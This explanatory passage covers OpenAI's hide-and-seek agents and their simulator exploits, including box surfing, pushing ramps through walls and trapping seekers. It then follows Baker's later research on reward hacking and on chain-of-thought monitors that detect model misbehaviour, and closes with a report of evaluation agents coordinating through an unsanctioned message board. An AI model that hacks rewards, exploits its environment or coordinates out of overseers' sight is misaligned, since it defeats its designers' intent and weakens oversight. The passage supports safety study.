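Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist then at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta that projects of this kind had not settled which kind of ability they aimed to imitate. Evolution can fit an agent to one niche, whereas humans and other higher animals can solve problems they have never met before. The transfer tests suggest that hide-and-seek achieved something closer to adaptation to a niche. Baker told the magazine that the agents were very far from anything he would consider intelligent.

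*A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about autocurricula in general. Researchers usually measure the progress of autocurricula by harder tasks and stronger policies, but neither shows that an agent has acquired parts it can recombine for other tasks. Without pressure to keep a compact set of reusable parts, self-play may accumulate brittle policies and tricks that work in only one task. The hide-and-seek agents fit this description fairly well, since they kept improving at their game but gained little that helped them elsewhere.

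Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, doubted that the experiment was useful. AI systems had already invented strategies in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and he saw no groundbreaking methods in hide-and-seek. Mordatch replied that these agents had room to grow because they had taught themselves to make tools instead of just learning to win.

Jaśkowski was right about the methods, and Baker and colleagues described their algorithms as standard. Mordatch's answer describes the aim better than the result. Assembling forts from boxes is a kind of making, but the agents used the ramps as they found them, and the researchers had supplied every part. Still, the agents received no reward for handling objects, whereas earlier studies had mostly made tool use the goal.

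Another concern was that the agents needed 480 million rounds of training. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, objected in *Ready or Not* that this confines such techniques to simulation, since a physical robot might wear out after thousands of games. One possible solution is to train in simulation and then move the policy to a robot, as Baker's former robotics team had done. But this helps only with strategies that also work on a physical robot, which could not surf on a box as the simulated seekers did.

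Baker and colleagues acknowledged that the agents needed an enormous amount of experience, and presented the work as a proof of concept. They thought the environment would probably not yield more than six stages without changes. Hide-and-seek is therefore not an example of unlimited growth in complexity, although they hoped richer environments might produce it.

### Replications and later work

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication of all six stages. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal (2023), in *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem*, reproduced chasing and fort building with agents that could fly. Flying made ramps pointless, so the researchers replaced them with windows and doorways that the hiders could block. They also rewarded the hiders for closing these openings and made the arena harder in four steps as the hiders improved. Hiders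 trained without these steps only learned to run away.

This only weakly supports the original result, because directly rewarding agents for closing doors makes the forts much less emergent. The failure without a designed curriculum is also weak evidence against the original result, since that comparison lasted only 3.3 million time steps. The reported training times aren't comparable. Kamal and colleagues report that their hiders built shelters after 2.3 million steps, against 25 million for OpenAI's, but the OpenAI figure counts episodes of 240 steps each, or about 6 billion steps.

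A faster simulator could make a proper replication practical. Shacklett, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the game to run thousands of copies at once on a single graphics processor. Their version simulated 1.9 million steps per second, about 270 times as many as OpenAI's released simulator. They estimated that the whole progression would take 115 billion steps and about a day and a half.

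Shacklett and colleagues also estimated that forts and ramp use would appear in under four hours, compared with 40 days using OpenAI's released simulator on a desktop processor. The four-hour figure seems to leave out the time to train the network, because simulating 100 million episodes at that speed would alone take about three and a half hours. All of these estimates are projections from the simulator's speed, and they did not report agents that had gone through the stages.

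The most recent version of the experiment, described in the MirroS technical report *AgentGarten* (2026), used a pretrained AI model, so the agents started with knowledge of what a ramp is. In each game of hide-and-seek, one hider arranged the scene, and then one seeker took its turn. The agents received computer-generated images from their own viewpoint and acted by writing short Python programs. After each round of five games, both sides reviewed their attempts and wrote lessons for the next round.

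Hiders had built a shelter from panels by round 4 (at most 20 games), and seekers had used a ramp to cross a wall by round 10 (at most 50 games). The 2019 agents took 25 million and 100 million episodes to do the same. After one jump fell short, a seeker moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. According to the report, these numbers are not a direct measure of efficiency, because the 2019 agents started with random networks and had to learn even how to move. The new agents brought general knowledge of tools and geometry from their earlier training, so their success does not show that competition alone would have led them to use tools.

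## Did the group treat unexpected behavior as a safety problem?

The hide-and-seek team reported that its agents exploited flaws in the simulation, but it treated this mainly as a difficulty in building environments. In its paper and blog post, the team wrote much more about the promise of unexpected behavior than about its risks. Baker discussed safety more directly in 2020, and most of his recent papers are about detecting misbehavior in language models.

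### New strategies and exploits

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way that defeats the designers' intent. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns reward when it sees no mess, so it disables its own vision.

Agents in OpenAI's experiments found strategies that their designers had not foreseen but that the rules allowed, which is not reward hacking. Agents also exploited flaws in the environment. A wall that agents can pass through is an example of such a flaw.

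The best example of an unforeseen strategy comes from a food-protection variant of hide-and-seek that Baker and colleagues describe in an appendix. Three hiders defend 50 food pellets from two seekers, and it no longer matters whether the hiders are seen. The pellets are scattered over a central square with sides two-thirds as long as the arena's. Whenever a seeker collects a pellet, each seeker receives +3 and each hider −3. The hiders have seven long boxes. Only the hiders can move during the first 100 of the 200 time steps, and only the seekers can move during the last 60.

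The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. After about 70 billion samples of experience, the hiders instead learned to push the motionless seekers into a corner and wall them in. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, then fetched a box to close the trap without blocking its teammates' way out. Baker and colleagues called this behavior "completely surprising".

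A related game suggests why the large fort never appeared. In that game, food kept reappearing at new places within a smaller central square, and the hiders could eat it only while hidden. They learned to enclose the square when its sides were one-fifth as long as the arena's, but when the sides were one-quarter as long, they ignored the food and built a small fort for themselves. Enclosing the much larger area in the food-protection game was probably beyond them. Two immobile seekers were easier to enclose because they took up little space and the corner already supplied two of the walls.

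The strategy was also hard to discourage. The standard version of the food-protection game penalized hiders for going near the outer walls after the preparation phase. When the researchers removed this penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers in half the time, and one hider stayed inside the trap with them. When the researchers applied the penalty throughout the episode, the hiders took twice as long to learn the strategy, and they carried it out by staying near the center and pushing the seekers into the corner with a long box.

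This was not reward hacking in the usual sense, since the hiders' task was to protect the food and they did so without exploiting a fault in the simulator. But a strategy can be unwanted even if it follows the rules. Someone who asks a robot to guard food may not want it to imprison anyone who might take some. The hiders' reward depended almost entirely on the number of pellets lost, so it gave them no reason to prefer building a fort to imprisoning the seekers.

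Other surprises did depend on flaws. Before the team penalized agents for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly, according to Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarized OpenAI's examples. The box shielded them from view, so they could keep earning the reward for hiding. The team set the penalty at −10 for going outside a square 18 meters across, compared with the single point at stake in each time step. In a simpler version of the arena, agents also lost reward for taking an object outside.

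Inverse reported that hiders also discovered they could push a ramp at a suitable angle straight through the arena's outer wall and out of play. Seekers could exploit ramps too, launching themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

In the fourth of the six stages, hiders learned to lock ramps out of the seekers' reach. Pushing a ramp through a wall also keeps it from the seekers and can earn the hiders the same reward, but it requires one solid object to pass through another. The team's statistics on object movement would not necessarily have revealed this difference. Baker and colleagues acknowledged that such statistics can be ambiguous, because the distance an object has moved does not show its direction.

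### Was box surfing an exploit?

Baker and colleagues count box surfing as the fifth stage of their agents' progress, but they also list it among the exploits at the end of the paper. Both descriptions are fair. Surfing helped the seekers find the hiders, as the reward intended, so it was not a clear case of reward hacking. But it did exploit the environment, since it worked only because the simulator let agents push themselves along without touching the ground.

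The team added a penalty for leaving the play area to stop hiders from running away endlessly, but it kept surfing in the game and presented it as a result. One likely reason is that endless running ends the contest, whereas surfing gave the hiders a new problem to solve. This distinction is sensible for studying how competition creates new tasks. It is less useful for safety, where it matters more whether the designers would have ruled out a behavior if they had thought of it.

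### What the group said at the time

In the closing paragraph of their 2019 paper, Baker and colleagues write that the agents were "very skilled at exploiting small inaccuracies in the design of the environment", and call for research into ways of generating environments without "these unwanted behaviors". They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a 2018 collection of anecdotes about digital evolution co-written by Jeff Clune, who later led the team. So they knew their observations were relevant to safety research, and John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had commented on their manuscript.

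But the group's proposed remedy is a better environment. This makes sense in a simulation, where researchers can repair a wall and retrain the agents. It would help less with an agent already working in the real world, where mistakes have consequences and researchers can't change the physics.

A short section of OpenAI's blog post, "Surprising behaviors", likewise treats the exploits as a lesson from the project. It warns that building environments "is not easy" and that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit them or the physics engine. Neither the post nor the paper's closing paragraph discusses what similar behavior might lead to outside a simulation.

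Baker reportedly told IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, that such exploits would be "a safety problem down the road". He included IEEE in a list of "cool press coverage" in his September 2019 note on the release. The reported remark is the group's plainest known statement on the subject. It describes a future problem, which was reasonable when the agents could only move around a simulated arena.

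Baker took a different tone with Quanta Magazine, saying that the team had not expected box surfing to happen, "but it was exciting when it did." According to the magazine, the researchers saw the unexpected behaviors as proof that their system could discover tasks they had not anticipated.

The group's main message was closer to optimism about self-play. In *Competitive Self Play*, an earlier post about simulated wrestlers and soccer players, OpenAI said it was increasingly confident that self-play would be "a core part of powerful AI systems in the future". The hide-and-seek post suggested that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". It also mentioned, as a point of interest, that the team had not known its environment supported some of the strategies.

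This hope is in tension with the concern about exploits. The method was attractive because agents could discover behavior their designers had not specified, but this also makes them hard to predict. Baker and colleagues recognized part of the difficulty. They expected that judging agents by watching them would become "intractable" as environments grew, and they proposed transfer tests as an alternative. But those tests measure abilities such as memory and construction, so an agent could do well on all of them and still push a ramp through a wall whenever this brought more reward.

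The group responded somewhat differently to its 2017 language experiment. The researchers changed the training conditions when they did not want the languages that emerged, and OpenAI warned that more complex languages would be hard to interpret. The group did not describe this difficulty as a danger, but human understanding of AI systems later became central to Baker's work.

### Safety in Baker's 2020 paper

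Baker (2020) discussed safety at greater length in the broader impact section of *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*. NeurIPS required all authors to include such a section that year, but Baker's arguments are specific to his experiment.

Baker argues that agents that always cooperate would not be safe. If agents meet only cooperative partners in training, uncooperative behavior will be unfamiliar to them, and nobody can guarantee how they will respond to it. He gives the example of two organizations that send agents to negotiate a deal. Each agent should be able to cooperate without letting the other side exploit it. An agent that works with two people whose aims conflict should also expect that one of them may not cooperate.

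He writes that his own approach, letting agents choose when to cooperate and when to betray, "may bring a host of additional safety problems", and that it will be even harder to guarantee that they choose correctly than with purely cooperative agents. His example is tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a player begins by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Two such players cooperate indefinitely unless one betrays the other by accident, after which they never return to steady cooperation.

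In Baker's experiment, each player receives 2 in a round when both cooperate and 0 when both betray. If only one betrays, that player receives 4 and the other −2. After a single accidental betrayal, two tit-for-tat players take turns betraying each other, so each averages 1 per round, half of what they received before the mistake. A second mistake can leave them betraying each other in every round, for an average of 0.

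One of Baker's results raises a further concern that the section does not mention. In a simulated world called Oasis, three agents earn +1 for each time step they survive and a large negative reward when they die. They lose health constantly, regain it by eating and can attack one another, but there is only enough food for two. With Baker's training method, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, which indicates that the other two had formed a coalition and mostly kept it away from the food.

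Baker presents this as a promising sign of team formation. As a group, the agents died less often and earned more reward on average than agents trained only to serve themselves, whose deaths were spread fairly evenly. But the excluded agent did badly despite the higher average. Cooperation within a team can harm those outside it, so showing that agents have learned to cooperate is not enough to show that they are safe.

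The paper ends with the same hope as the hide-and-seek work. Baker wanted future agents to "endlessly learn and complexify" under social pressure. He thought the work was not directly relevant to the AI applications of the time.

### Baker and the monitoring of reasoning

Baker's publications gradually shifted toward safety. The first safety paper listed after *Video PreTraining* (2022) on his page in an online computer science bibliography is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024). It examines whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full abilities of a stronger model, which will matter if AI systems become too capable for people to check their work. In March 2025 he co-authored a paper on monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior, and three more on the subject had followed by March 2026. He also contributed to a study of language models with simpler, more interpretable internal circuits.

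A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a second model usually reads this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The hide-and-seek agents produced no such text, only movements, so the researchers had to infer from videos and statistics what the agents had learned.

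In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues published *Chain of thought monitorability*, a position paper on the value of chain-of-thought monitoring for safety. Its roughly 40 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Several had earlier connections to the multi-agent research. Jakub Pachocki had worked with Mordatch on the simulated sumo wrestlers, David Farhi's conversations with Baker had led to the 2020 paper, and Anca Dragan had co-authored *Translating Neuralese*.

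Baker was one of three advisers on the position paper, according to Korbak's talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*. Korbak recommended that developers consider measurements of how well they can monitor a model when deciding how to train and deploy it. He noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun to discuss the subject in the reports they publish with new models.

To use such measurements, developers first need a way to make them. Baker was a co-author of *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The researchers defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. It therefore depends on both the monitor and the agent. They built 13 evaluations with 24 environments, using three methods:

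- **Intervention:** the researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can find in the reasoning why the model's behavior changed.
- **Process:** experts list the few possible ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems that a proof could use, and the monitor has to identify which steps the model took.
- **Outcome:** the researchers choose a property they can measure reliably, such as whether a model hacked its reward in a coding task, and the monitor has to predict it.

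In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that had only the model's actions and final answers. Models were also easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer. Developers can therefore choose between a large model that reasons little and a smaller model that reasons for longer and achieves similar results. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax".

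Follow-up questions also helped. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it questions such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning that followed. This reasoning was more informative than the model's direct answers. These results come from controlled tests, and OpenAI acknowledges that they may not carry over to real misbehavior. The company later released datasets and code from the project so that other developers could report comparable results.

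In his 2025 NeurIPS talk, *The Importance and Fragility of CoT Monitorability*, Baker described chain-of-thought monitoring as highly effective for catching misbehavior by advanced reasoning models, both in training and in use. But such monitoring may be fragile, and OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that it will become harder as models become more intelligent.

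In 2019, Baker and his colleagues on the hide-and-seek project wanted environments in which agents would not learn unwanted behavior, but they left that problem to future research. OpenAI now uses monitoring for a similar problem. In a job posting for its monitorability team, it reports that its monitors look for misbehavior during its largest reinforcement learning runs, and that staff use the findings to improve the reward functions and environments. Developers can now search a model's written reasoning for evidence of an exploit, as well as watch what the model does.

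Baker's latest known paper, from March 2026, reports that reasoning models have difficulty controlling their chains of thought. OpenAI called this limitation reassuring for safety in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Baker's current role is uncertain. He is not among the 15 authors listed on OpenAI's November 2026 study of monitorability, but that alone does not show that he has left the field or the company.

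In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity evaluation. This is a current example of unplanned coordination between agents, but it did not result from the group's work.
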